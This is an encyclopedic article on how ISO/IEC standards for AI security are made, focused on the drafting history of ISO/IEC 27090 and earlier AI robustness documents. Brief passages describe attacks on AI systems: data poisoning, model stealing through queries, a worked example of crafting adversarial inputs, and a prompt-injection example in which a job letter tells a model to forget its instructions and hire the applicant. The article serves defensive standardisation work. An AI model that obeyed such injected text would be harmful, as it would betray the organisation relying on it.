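# ISO/IEC standards for the security of AI systems

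## How ISO/IEC security standards are made and used

ISO/IEC standards for the security of AI systems set out how organizations can protect these systems against deliberate attack. Two bodies based in Geneva publish them jointly: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most fields of industry, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national standards organizations, called national bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom and DIN for Germany. Following a standard is voluntary, but a standard gains force when a customer writes it into a contract, a regulator refers to it, or an auditor certifies companies against it.

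ISO/IEC 27090, published on 14 October 2026, is the first ISO/IEC standard on attacks specific to AI. It belongs to the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, which is decades older than the current wave of AI, and it went through the same committees and balloting process as the rest of that family.

### The committees and the people in them

ISO and IEC share a committee for information technology, called JTC 1. Each country has one vote there, even if one organization represents it at ISO and another at IEC. JTC 1 leaves most drafting to subcommittees, and two of them matter for AI security. SC 27, which covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy, wrote ISO/IEC 27090. SC 42, which covers artificial intelligence, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly inside an organization.

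ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SC 27 Business Plan 2022* (2022) describes SC 42 as the focus of JTC 1's work on AI. It adds that many AI standards have security and privacy components, so the two subcommittees have to cooperate closely.

SC 27 dates from 1990, when it had 18 participating countries. By August 2026 it had 55 participating and 39 observing countries, more than 2,000 registered experts, 257 publications and 69 standards under development (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). DIN runs the secretariat. Five working groups draft the standards, covering management systems, cryptography, security evaluation and testing, security controls and services, and identity management and privacy.

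The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* sets the rules for this process. ISO/IEC (2026) reissued it in July 2026 as a single edition for both organizations. It lets each national body choose how involved to be in a committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. If it misses a ballot and doesn't answer a reminder satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer. An observing member, or O-member, receives the drafts and may comment and attend meetings. But every national body may vote on the two late drafts of an International Standard, whatever its status in the committee.

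Individual experts write the text. A P-member appoints them to a working group, but once there they act in a personal capacity and do not speak for their country. Outside organizations can take part through a liaison, which gives them no vote:

- Category A is for membership organizations that contribute to a whole committee. They may appoint experts and propose new projects.
- Category B is for intergovernmental organizations that want to follow the work.
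- Category C is for organizations that contribute to one working group only.

A liaison organization must be not-for-profit, and two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree to admit it. A commercial AI developer therefore has no seat of its own. Its staff can take part through a national body or an association in liaison, or attend at most two meetings as guests.

Participation in SC 27 is uneven across regions. Its business plan reported 1,905 experts in December 2021, of whom 40% came from Europe, 36% from Asia Pacific, 21% from the Americas and 3% from Africa. These figures are five years old and measure registrations rather than work done.

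### What "consensus" means

The ISO/IEC Directives define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, but the process must try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Consensus depends mostly on whether there is "sustained opposition". An objector has to raise the point at a minuted meeting and maintain it. The committee's leadership then judges whether an important part of the interests concerned supports the objection. If not, the leadership records it and proceeds. Otherwise, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it but need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state explicitly that sustained opposition is not a veto. The objector can appeal. If there is still doubt about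 consensus on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting can settle the matter.

So a single country that keeps objecting cannot block a text, though it can slow one down, because committees have to respond to every comment they receive. The chair also has considerable discretion, since the Directives don't specify which interests count as "concerned" in a given case. Consensus in this sense applies only to drafting. Once a draft goes to a formal ballot, the count of the national bodies' votes decides the outcome.

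### From first idea to published standard

ISO tracks each project with a four-digit code. The first two digits give the stage, and the last two give the position within it: 00 for registration, 20 for the start of the main action, 60 for its end, and a number in the nineties for the decision. A project at 40.20 has just gone out for its first full ballot, 40.99 means the draft may proceed, and 60.60 means the standard has been published. The ballot periods below come from ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024), the rules in force for JTC 1 until October 2026.

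| Code | Stage | Document | What it takes to move on | Time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | Committee decision | None fixed |
| 10 | Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from at least five P-members (four in small committees) | 12 weeks, or 8 |
| 20 | Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | None fixed |
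| 30 | Committee | Committee draft | Consensus of the P-members, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks |
| 40 | Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, after 8 for translation |
| 50 | Approval | Final Draft International Standard (FDIS) | Same as for the DIS | 8 weeks |
| 60 | Publication | International Standard | Correction of errors only | Up to 6 weeks |
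| 90 | Review | Published standard | Usually a simple majority of P-members voting | 20 weeks |

At stages 40 and 50, a draft needs support from at least two-thirds of the P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. If only 40 P-members vote on a DIS, with 29 in favour and 11 against, the draft has 72.5% support but fails because 27.5% of the votes are negative. If four observing countries also vote yes, the 11 negative votes become exactly a quarter of 44, and the draft passes. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

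The DIS ballot is also the last real chance to change the content. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, JTC 1 skips the FDIS and the draft goes straight to publication. If it passes but the comments call for technical changes, the working group revises it and the chair submits it as an FDIS or for another DIS ballot. If it fails, the committee can revise it and run another ballot, return to a committee draft, publish it as a lesser type of document, or cancel the project.

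Countries can only accept or reject an FDIS. ISO and IEC keep any technical comments on an approved FDIS for the standard's next review. Under the 2024 rules, the central office had up to 12 weeks to distribute the FDIS, followed by 8 weeks of voting and up to 6 weeks for publication. The technical content of a new standard can therefore be half a year old when it is published, even if every deadline is met.

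The proposal ballot, the committee consultation, the DIS translation and ballot, and the FDIS ballot take 48 weeks in total if each runs once at its default length. This excludes the time experts spend writing, meeting and answering comments.

### Deadlines, extensions and review

Until October 2026, every JTC 1 project followed one of three tracks, which allowed 18, 24 or 36 months from project approval to publication. The draft international standard (DIS) had to be ready 12 months before the end of the track, so a team on the 18-month track had six months to produce one. A committee that needed more time could ask for one extension of up to nine months. If it missed a limit date without taking action, the project lapsed automatically.

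SC 27 has often used the long track. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Resolutions 40th SC27 Plenary Oct2024* (2024) set 36 months for a revision of ISO/IEC 27004, which deals with measuring information security. The plan scheduled a working draft for December 2024, a committee draft for December 2025, a Draft International Standard (DIS) for December 2026 and publication for December 2027. Three amendments, each adding one cryptographic mechanism to an existing standard, also got 36 months. The same meeting granted several nine-month extensions to allow for additional technical work, a change of document type, and a discussion with ISO's editor about a title and scope.

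A change to one standard can take years to reach the others in the family. SC 27 had completed a new edition of ISO/IEC 27002, its catalogue of security controls, by March 2022. According to SC 27's business plan, at least nine other documents then needed revision to match it. One was ISO/IEC 27017, the version for cloud services. The 2024 extension moved its publication deadline to July 2026, more than four years after the new edition of ISO/IEC 27002 was completed.

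Marco Rossi, ISO's director of standardization and technical policy, has since announced new rules in a May 2026 circular, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. They were due to apply from 5 October 2026, nine days before ISO/IEC 27090 came out, so practically all the drafting of that standard fell under the older rules. The new rules drop the three tracks and require every project to reach the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard.

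For JTC 1, Rossi's description of the new rules as a single, stricter timeline is only partly true. The old limit was 45 months to publication, including any extension, while the new one allows 48 months just to reach the approval stage, before the final vote and publication. Preliminary work, which may now take up to 24 months, does not count towards either limit. The new rules do shorten the final vote from eight weeks to six, and preliminary items now lapse a year earlier than under ISO's previous limit.

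Under the 2024 rules, a committee had to review an International Standard within five years of publication and confirm it, revise it, withdraw it, or declare it stable enough to need no further regular review. The committee could confirm the standard only if at least five countries had adopted or used it. From May 2027, a "stability date" replaces this review. This is the year up to which users can expect the text to stay the same, and it is printed on the drafts and listed online. For a first edition, the date can be at most five years ahead, but each later confirmation can add up to 12 years.

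A committee may start a revision earlier whenever it sees a need. It cannot issue an update as a correction, since corrections are only for errors and ambiguities that could lead to wrong or unsafe use. Changing a passage that is merely out of date requires an amendment or a new edition, both of which go through drafting stages and ballots.

### Guidance, requirements and the lesser documents

Some International Standards contain requirements. These use the word "shall", and an auditor can check whether an organization meets them. Others give guidance and use "should". No organization can obtain a certificate against guidance, because ignoring a recommendation does not violate the standard. Both kinds go through the same ballots and carry the same "ISO/IEC" prefix, so a document's number does not show which kind it is. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 contain requirements, while ISO/IEC 27002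 and ISO/IEC 27090 give guidance.

ISO and IEC publish two lesser types of document for subjects that are not ready for a full standard. A Technical Specification covers a subject that is still developing. It may contain requirements, and it needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting. A Technical Report may contain only information, without requirements or recommendations, and needs a simple majority. Neither has to pass the enquiry ballot of all national bodies, so both are quicker to produce but have less standing than a full standard. A project can change from one type to the other while it is under way. In 2024, on instructions from ISO's central office, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 changed ISO/IEC 27103 from a report to a specification and therefore gave the project nine more months.

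### The 27000 family at work: a stolen laptop

ANSI, the American national body, describes the family in *ISO/IEC 27000:2026*, an introduction to the latest overview standard. The family has three core documents. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for an information security management system (ISMS), meaning the policies, risk process and controls that an organization must run and keep improving. ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on the controls, and ISO/IEC 27005 on the risks. Of the three, companies get certified only against ISO/IEC 27001, which ranks third in ISO's survey of management system standards.

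ISO/IEC 27001 does not prescribe a fixed set of protections. It prescribes a cycle:

1. Management decides how much risk the organization will accept.
2. Staff identify what could harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, name an owner for each risk, and estimate how likely and how serious it is.
3. For each risk above the accepted level they choose a treatment, and the controls that the treatment needs.
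4. They compare those controls with the 93 reference controls in an annex to the standard, to make sure that they have not overlooked a necessary one.
5. They put the controls in place, check the results through internal audits and management reviews, fix what has gone wrong, and begin again.

The 93 controls fall into four groups: 37 organizational, 8 concerning people, 14 physical and 34 technological. A company does not have to implement all of them, but it must account for each one in its Statement of Applicability. This document lists the controls the company has chosen, gives the reason for each, notes whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any of the 93.

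The staff of a hypothetical accounting firm carry client tax files on laptops. ISO/IEC 27005 offers the firm two ways to identify the risk. It can start from an event, such as a thief taking a laptop from a train, and ask what would follow, or it can start from an asset, here the laptop and its files, and ask what threatens it and where it is weak. Either way, the firm records the same risk. Two laptops went missing last year, so the likelihood is fairly high, and a leak of tax files would be serious. The risk is above the level the partners accept.

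The firm can avoid the risk by banning client files from laptops, share it through insurance, knowingly retain it, or modify it with controls. It chooses to encrypt every disk, prohibit leaving laptops unattended, and require losses to be reported the same day. All three measures have counterparts among the 93 controls, covering the use of cryptography, the security of assets off the premises and the reporting of security events. ISO/IEC 27002 adds practical advice on each. In the Statement of Applicability, the firm marks the cryptography control as included, gives the laptop risk as the reason, and records the control as implemented.

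Some months later an auditor from a certification body reads that line and asks to see 12 laptops. Three have no disk encryption. The auditor records a nonconformity because ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organization to carry out its own plan for treating risks, and the firm's plan includes encryption. The firm encrypts the disks, but it also has to find the cause. It finds that a branch office bought the three laptops itself and bypassed the usual set-up. The firm changes its purchasing procedure, and the auditor checks the change before closing the finding.

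The firm chose to encrypt its laptops because of its own risk assessment, not because ISO/IEC 27001 required it. Once the firm adopted that control, an auditor could hold the firm to it. If the laptops had stored no client data, the firm could have left out encryption and justified the omission in its Statement of Applicability. Advice from a guidance standard can also become auditable once an organization adopts it as a control. The weak point in this process is the risk assessment. An auditor can challenge a careless one, but if neither the firm nor the auditor thinks of a threat, the firm won't adopt a control for it and the audit won't reveal the gap.

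Securing an AI system also means protecting its training data, the model itself, and the text it receives from users and documents. An attacker can corrupt the training data, copy the model or hide instructions in the input. None of these attacks appears in the 93 controls, which were written for information systems in general.

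## The first ISO/IEC documents on AI security, 2017 to 2023

JTC 1 took up AI as a subject of its own in 2017, when it founded a new subcommittee, SC 42. JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, had already existed for 27 years, but SC 42 produced most of what ISO and IEC published about attacks on AI over the next five years.

### Two subcommittees with a claim to the subject

JTC 1 voted unanimously to create SC 42, a subcommittee on artificial intelligence, at a meeting in Vladivostok. The ballot paper that followed, IEC's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* (2017), gave IEC's management board until 17 November 2017 to ratify the decision. SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2020). JTC 1 had set it up as a "system integration entity", which meant it would both write standards and guide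 other committees that work on AI applications.

The scopes of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, which covers security, and SC 42, which covers AI, do not settle which subcommittee is responsible for AI security, because neither excludes it. SC 27's March 2022 business plan called for close cooperation but included no rule for which subcommittee should develop a standard that is only about attacks on AI.

In the plan, SC 27's working group on security controls, WG 4, reported a growing number of projects on big data and AI. Its practice was to cooperate with other interested committees by asking them for co-editors. But the three drafts it listed as in progress dealt with suppliers, public key infrastructure and the Internet of Things, not AI. The only AI draft in the plan belonged to the privacy group, WG 5.

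| Document | Date | Type | Subcommittee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | May 2020 | Technical Report | SC 42 | Trustworthiness of AI, including attacks |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | March 2021 | Technical Report | SC 42 | Ways to assess the robustness of neural networks |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | International Standard | SC 42 | Concepts and vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC TR 27563 | 2023 | Technical Report | SC 27 | Security and privacy in AI use cases |
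| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | August 2023 | International Standard | SC 42 | Mathematical proof of robustness |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | 2023 | International Standard | SC 42 | Life cycle of AI systems |

### The attacks SC 42 listed in 2020

ISO/IEC TR 24028 surveys trustworthiness, which SC 42 defined as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Security is one of many characteristics of trustworthiness, along with reliability, privacy and safety. India adopted the text unchanged, and readers can find it in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

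The part on AI-specific security threats takes up about a page and a half of a 35-page text. It covers four kinds of attack:

- In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data to manipulate the model's results. Models that keep learning from new data on the internet are especially exposed.
- In an adversarial attack, the attacker slightly alters an input, such as a traffic sign, so that a sound model misclassifies it.
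- In model stealing, an outsider sends the model a large number of queries and trains a copy on the answers.
- Attacks on the underlying software and hardware can make the model skip a calculation, corrupt its training or leak data.

A separate part on privacy adds that queries can expose sensitive information about individuals and that AI can re-identify people by combining data from several sources.

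SC 42 described an arms race over adversarial attacks in which new defences were "often rendered useless within a few weeks". But it added that such attacks are hard to generalize and depend on close knowledge of a network's internal structure, which companies usually keep hidden.

That reassurance is weaker than it looks, because the next passage explains how an outsider can copy a model by querying it. Rob van der Veer (2024) notes in *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* that a stolen copy helps an attacker craft adversarial inputs. He works at the consultancy Software Improvement Group and has worked on several of these standards, including ISO/IEC 27090.

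TR 24028 gives much less detail on how to counter attacks. For poisoning, it suggests filtering anomalies out of the training data. Its chapter on mitigation has headings for bias, privacy, hardware faults and functional safety, but none for attacks. The closest passage, on robustness, calls for large training sets that include noisy data, although noise is a poor approximation of what an attacker would do.

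### Random disturbance and a deliberate search

TR 24028 defines a system as robust if it maintains its level of performance under any condition. Those conditions could include a dirty camera lens or a person trying to fool the camera. A model that copes very well with a dirty lens can still fail completely when someone tries to fool it.

Suppose a simple model reads 100 brightness values from an image. It adds some and subtracts the others, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. For one picture, the total is 50. Now let every value shift by one unit, up or down.

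If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total typically changes by about 10, the square root of 100. For the model to miss the stop sign, the total has to fall by 50, so at least 75 of the 100 shifts must go the wrong way. The chance of that is about one in 3.5 million, so someone who tested the model with a million random disturbances would probably never see it fail.

An attacker who knows which values the model adds and which it subtracts can shift each of the 100 values so that it lowers the total. The total then falls by 100, to −50, and the model misses the sign every time, even though no single value has moved further than it did in the random case. The difference grows with the size of the input. With 10,000 values, random shifts typically change the total by about 100, while an attacker can change it by 10,000.

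To show that the model withstands an attacker, a tester has to rule out every harmful combination of changes up to some limit. In this example the limit is easy to find. If no value moves by as much as half a unit, the total cannot fall by 50, so the answer stays the same. This reasoning covers infinitely many inputs, which random trials cannot do.

Finding the worst input, or proving that none exists, is much harder for a real neural network than for a simple sum. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 1* (2021) sorts the available methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on data. Empirical methods include field trials and benchmarks. Formal methods use mathematics to prove a property, such as a "maximum stable space", the region around an input where the model's answer stays the same. In the example, that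 region extends just under half a unit per value. Abstract interpretation, one of the techniques covered, calculates bounds for a whole set of inputs at once instead of trying them one by one.

SC 42 expanded on the formal methods in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), a full International Standard on how to select, apply and manage them. It sets out criteria for four properties: stability (whether the output changes as the input varies), sensitivity (how much it changes), relevance (which parts of the input matter to the output) and reachability (which states the system can get into).

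These proofs are useful against attackers, but they only hold within the region the tester has chosen. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, changes a few values by a lot, so it falls outside a limit of half a unit per value. Robustness to altered inputs also does not stop someone from copying the model through queries, and a network trained on poisoned data may be robust and still give the wrong answer. In Part 1, SC 42 called the subject an open area of research, with limits to both testing and validation. The series also initially covered only neural networks. A fifth part was proposed in May 2024, according to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 5*, to examine whether the methodology works for other AI algorithms.

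### Vocabulary, life cycle and use cases

TR 24028 had to define 49 terms itself, including "artificial intelligence" and "training". In 2022, ISO/IEC 22989 provided a common vocabulary for AI standards. This helps security indirectly, because a developer and a customer can hardly divide up the work of protecting a model if they disagree about what counts as the model and what counts as its training data.

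ISO/IEC 5338 describes the life cycle of an AI system, from first idea to retirement. Its lead author, van der Veer, explains the need for it in slides that cite a 2023 benchmark by his own employer, Software Improvement Group. According to the benchmark, data scientists were building AI systems in the lab that were hard to maintain, undocumented and insecure, and had no test code. The slides do not give the number of systems behind this finding.

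The standard builds on ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the general standard for the software life cycle, and adds what is particular to AI. Several of these additions matter for security:

- Developers keep track of where data came from, which helps them trace a poisoned data set.
- Engineers work with real data during development, so the development environment needs protection too.
- Configuration management covers training data and models as well as code.
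- Operators watch for models that have gone stale or drifted, and consider destroying the data when they retire a system.

The life cycle also helps to sort threats. Van der Veer presents a framework from the OWASP AI Exchange, an open project on AI security, in which model theft appears in three places. An attacker can copy a model through its answers, take it from the development environment, or break into the running system. Limiting queries helps only against the first.

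SC 27's own contribution from this period was ISO/IEC TR 27563, which could not make recommendations because it was a Technical Report. In March 2022 the draft had the broad title "Impact of security and privacy in artificial intelligence". By July it had become "Security and privacy in artificial intelligence use cases", according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *Overview of SC 27 Structure, Members and Work Programme* (2022). The use cases came mainly from an SC 42 collection, ISO/IEC TR 24030, so here the two subcommittees did divide the work, with SC 42 gathering the examples and SC 27 looking at their security and privacy.

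### The gap that ISO/IEC 27090 was meant to fill

In early 2022, TR 24028 listed attacks on AI systems without giving recommendations, while the recommendations in ISO/IEC 27002 were not written for AI. WG 4 was studying how to combine the two. Its preliminary work item, ISO/IEC 7699, was titled "Guidance for addressing security threats and failures in artificial intelligence" and had reached its second preliminary version by 19 May 2022.

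As ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 summarized it, the reasoning behind the study was that attackers can make AI systems fail by exploiting how developers build them and how heavily the systems rely on data. WG 4 wanted to describe these failures, trace them to the threats and weaknesses that cause them, and identify the measures needed. The guidance was for organizations that develop or use AI.

The study led to a formal project, which DIN's *Guidance for addressing security threats and failures in artificial intelligence systems* lists as number 27090, with a start date of 15 September 2022. NEN, the Dutch national body, sought experts for the project through Security Talent's *Contribute to a Security Standard for AI Systems*. NEN argued that organizations were generally not well prepared for attacks on their AI systems, and mentioned a documented attack on an email security system. The notice gave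 no figures and was meant to recruit people, so it is better evidence of the project's aims than of the state of AI security.

NEN also wrote that existing security measures still apply to AI systems. The new guidance would lead to further work, in which committees could adapt existing controls or define new ones, possibly in ISO/IEC 27002 and ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors could then check those controls.

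ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, put more emphasis on reusing existing standards. It argued that AI is in essence software, so general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 can reduce some of the risks if there is specific guidance on applying them to AI, though it acknowledged that this approach has limits. ENISA saw much of the missing work as adapting existing standards to AI, while WG 4 and NEN stressed weaknesses that ordinary software does not have.

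The published standard covers both conventional information security and threats specific to AI. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a summary by a reader of the text, lists clauses on AI threats, mitigations and applying information security, and an annex on AI-specific versions of conventional attacks. Another annex maps attacks to life cycle stages and assets. The standard draws on ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 5338 for the consequences of attacks at different points in a system's life, and on ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI governance standard ISO/IEC 38507 for detection and mitigation.

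IsecT does not mention TR 24028 or the 24029 series among these sources, but notes that the standard has many other references. The new standard and the 2020 report both cover poisoning, adversarial inputs (now called "evasion") and model stealing. This overlap alone does not show that WG 4 took them from the report, since all three were well known by then.

IsecT also observes that ISO/IEC 27090 is mainly about deliberate attacks and largely leaves out accidents such as design flaws and bugs. This fits the change of title from "failures" in the 2022 project to "compromises" in the final version, as listed in ISS's *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026). A model that breaks down under random noise, without an attacker, still falls mainly under SC 42's robustness series.

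## Drafting ISO/IEC 27090, 2022 to 2026

WG 4, the SC 27 working group on security controls, took about four years and five months to bring ISO/IEC 27090 from proposal to publication. SC 27 had planned on three years, and in October 2024 it was still aiming for May 2025. Because ISO sells the drafts and most committee papers are closed, the public record consists of catalogue entries, two sets of SC 27 resolutions, notes by one reader who followed the drafts, and one contributor's statements about his own part.

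### Where the time went

ISO (2022) listed the proposal in February 2022 as number 27090, on the 36-month track, with the date 3 May 2022. Neighbouring proposals in the list have dates exactly 12 weeks after their ballots opened, so the vote almost certainly closed on 3 May. DIN gives a later start date, 15 September 2022. SC 27 seems to have counted from May, because its planned publication date, as of 2024, was 36 months after the vote.

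| Step | Date | Time since previous step | SC 27's target in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the proposal closes (probable date) | 3 May 2022 | | |
| Comments on the committee draft close | 21 March 2024 | 22½ months | |
| DIS ballot opens | 16 April 2025 | 13 months | DIS by 15 December 2024 |
| DIS ballot closes | 9 or 10 July 2025 | 12 weeks | |
| FDIS registered | 12 March 2026 | 8 months | |
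| Standard published | 14 October 2026 | 7 months | 2 May 2025 |

Most of the later dates come from ISO's project records, as reprinted by other organizations: ISO/IEC (2024) for the committee draft, ISO/IEC (2025) for the close of the DIS vote, ISO/IEC (2026) for the FDIS and ISO/IEC (2026) for publication. The opening date of the DIS ballot is an inference from BSI's *Draft ISO/IEC 27090* (2025), which has a release date of 16 April, exactly 12 weeks before the German enquiry closed on 9 July.

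Two-thirds of the project's 232 weeks had passed before that ballot opened. At their default lengths, the committee consultation, the DIS translation and ballot, and the final vote take only 36 weeks in total. The rest of the time went into writing, answering comments, and waiting for meetings or for ISO's editors, but nobody outside the committee can work out how much time each took.

The eight months after the DIS vote are easier to explain, because the national bodies' comments must have led to technical changes. If the draft had needed none, ISO would have published it without an FDIS. The number and content of the comments are not public.

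The last step was also slow, taking ISO 31 weeks from registration to publication when the rules then in force allowed 26. The FDIS that ISO/IEC (2026) issued through DIN is dated June, so distribution probably took most or all of the 12 weeks allowed for it.

### The October 2024 plan

At its October 2024 plenary, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 approved target dates of 15 December 2024 for the DIS and 2 May 2025 for publication. The publication date was unachievable from the start, because eight weeks of translation and a 12-week ballot, counted from 15 December, would end on 4 May 2025. The plan also left no time to deal with national bodies' comments. The publication date was probably the end of the 36-month track, carried over from the original schedule rather than a new estimate.

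The ballot opened 16 days before the planned publication date. If translation took its full eight weeks, the draft reached ISO around mid-February, about two months late. The standard missed its target by 17 months, and most of that delay came later, in steps for which the plan included no time.

The project had fallen behind well before October. Its track required a DIS by early May 2024, only six weeks after comments on the committee draft closed. WG 4 could hardly have produced a DIS in that time even if it had met promptly. It held no meetings before the April plenary, so SC 27 passed no WG 4 resolutions there (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, 2024).

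The single nine-month extension would have moved the limit only to 2 February 2026, more than five weeks before ISO registered the FDIS. The project did not lapse, so SC 27 or JTC 1 presumably granted extra time. The October 2024 resolutions contain no extension for ISO/IEC 27090, and no later decision is public.

No public document gives a reason for the delay, although SC 27 recorded reasons for delays to two related projects at the same meeting. ISO/IEC 5181, on data provenance, got nine more months because consensus had taken longer than expected. ISO/IEC 27091, the companion standard on AI and privacy, got nine months because of "unforeseen circumstances, now resolved".

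Two circumstances may have contributed. WG 4 had an acting convenor, Faud Khan of Canada, from October to December 2024, before his regular term began. The project also depended heavily on Milan Patel of the United Kingdom, whom ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 named as the only editor of ISO/IEC 27090. An editor turns the working group's decisions into text. WG 4 had eight full projects with named editors at the time, and the other seven each had at least two co-editors. These facts don't prove a cause, and one good editor can work faster than several co-editors.

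Patel had enough contributors. By late 2024, six people from India alone had offered to work on the text, according to BIS, the Indian national body. Two came from BIS, and the others from the IT ministry, a government testing directorate, Jadavpur University and the engineering company Bosch.

IsecT, a consultancy whose summary of the standard is one of the few public accounts of its contents, attributed the delay to the standards process in general. In *AI security standard 27090*, posted on its ISO27001security website at the FDIS stage, it complained of the effort needed to align everyone involved and said an ISO standard usually takes "about 3+ years". ISO/IEC 27090 took more than four years. After the DIS ballot, IsecT had expected publication in mid-2026, which was some months too early.

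### From "failures" to "compromises"

The title changed three times, and the scope changed with it, though not always on the same day.

| When | What the guidance was to address, according to the title | Change in the scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to late 2024 | "Security threats and failures in" AI systems | "Specific to" AI systems added by late 2024 |
| April 2025 (DIS) | "Security threats to" AI systems | Old wording still in circulation |
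| By September 2025 | "Security threats and compromises to" AI systems | "Failures" replaced by "compromises" |
| By June 2026 (FDIS) | The same, without the opening words "Guidance for" | None |

WG 4 seems always to have meant "failures" caused by attacks. The Dutch call for experts that Security Talent published at the start of the project described them as "due to cyber-attacks". On its face, though, the word was the broadest of these terms, since it could also cover a model that breaks down because its designers chose the wrong training data. Dropping it therefore did more to prevent a misreading than to change the content.

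In 2025 IsecT also criticized the term "security failures", asking on its page *ISO/IEC 27090* whether it meant vulnerabilities, failed controls, events, incidents or compromises. WG 4 eventually settled on "compromises". There is no sign that it took the word from IsecT, but the original term was unclear, and other experts may well have said so in their ballot comments.

In ordinary security usage, a compromise is the result of a successful attack, such as a poisoned or copied model. Adding the word to the title made it cover harm as well as danger. The word reflects the content of the published text, which has a clause called "Types of potential compromise to AI systems", according to IsecT's current *ISO/IEC 27090* page.

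The more important change narrowed the scope to threats "specific to" AI systems. The committee draft of March 2024 covered security threats to AI systems, which, read plainly, includes guessing an administrator's password. The version that BIS listed later that year covered only threats specific to AI. The published standard does have an annex on the forms that conventional attacks take against AI, but an organization still has to rely mainly on ISO/IEC 27002 for guidance on protecting the server that runs its model.

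Neither the old wording nor the new covered harm that AI does to people outside the organization that owns it. IsecT points out that the standard also does not cover hackers and spammers who misuse AI, or AI systems that attack other AI systems. IsecT found these omissions hard to understand in a text finished in 2026, since some of these developments had been predicted when the project began.

The title included the words "Guidance for" when ISO registered the FDIS in March 2026, but DIN's edition in June omitted them. The type of document did not change, and ISO's abstract still describes the published standard as guidance.

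Public descriptions often lagged behind the drafts, so exact dating is risky. The entry for the DIS in ANSI's shop (ISO/IEC, 2025) combined the new title about "threats" with an abstract about "threats and failures". The German title was never updated. DIN's June 2026 entry still has "Fehlern" (faults or errors), more than a year after the English title dropped "failures".

### When prompt injection entered the text

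WG 4's proposal went out for ballot months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Prompt injection, in which a language model follows text in its input as an instruction, became a practical worry for most organizations only after that. Van der Veer illustrates it in his slides with a job application letter that includes a line telling the model to forget its previous instructions and hire the applicant.

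The published standard covers the attack. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* lists it together with "output injection", where the harm comes through the model's output. The attack must have been in the text by the FDIS, since WG 4 could not add technical material after that.

There is little evidence on whether the DIS of April 2025 covered prompt injection. In October 2025, IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* page listed poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion and model stealing, but not prompt injection. This omission does not show that WG 4 added the attack after the ballot, because IsecT introduced the list with "such as" and put the total at a dozen threats or more, leaving over half unnamed. Its description may also have been based on an older draft, since the abstract on the same page still had the old wording about failures.

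Prompt injection may have been added to the draft earlier. Van der Veer included it in the threat framework he presented on 19 February 2024, when the committee draft was open for comment and he was taking part in the work on ISO/IEC 27090. He was unlikely to leave out the best-known attack on language models when his own framework already covered it. It is therefore a reasonable guess that prompt injection was in the draft by the DIS of April 2025. Anyone who bought the DIS, which DIN sold from €74.40, could check.

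### The OWASP AI Exchange

Van der Veer's framework came from the AI Exchange, a project he founded at OWASP. OWASP is a software security foundation with open projects run by volunteers, and most programmers know its lists of common weaknesses in web applications. The AI Exchange started in late 2022 as a guide to AI security and privacy. By December 2024 it had 170 pages and 65 experts. It now has 383 pages, and OWASP credits 83 people from 25 countries.

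One purpose of OWASP's AI Exchange was to influence standards. The roadmap in its *AI Exchange Charter* includes feeding the guide into ISO/IEC 27090 and the rules for the EU AI Act, and the project describes its position as driving standards, not setting them. To make this easy, the contributors gave up their copyright, so anyone can use any part of the guide without naming the source. This suits a standards committee, but it also means that an ISO standard could include text from the AI Exchange without crediting it.

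OWASP had no obvious way into the committee. Van der Veer represented the Netherlands in a joint working group of CEN and CENELEC, which are European standards organizations. The group was writing security requirements for the AI Act (the later draft prEN 18282) and liaising with ISO on ISO/IEC 27090. In May 2024, he told OWASP's board in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary* that OWASP's involvement in both standards had until then "depended completely" on him (Van der Veer, 2024). Some people in the European committees had not taken OWASP seriously because it was not an official standards body.

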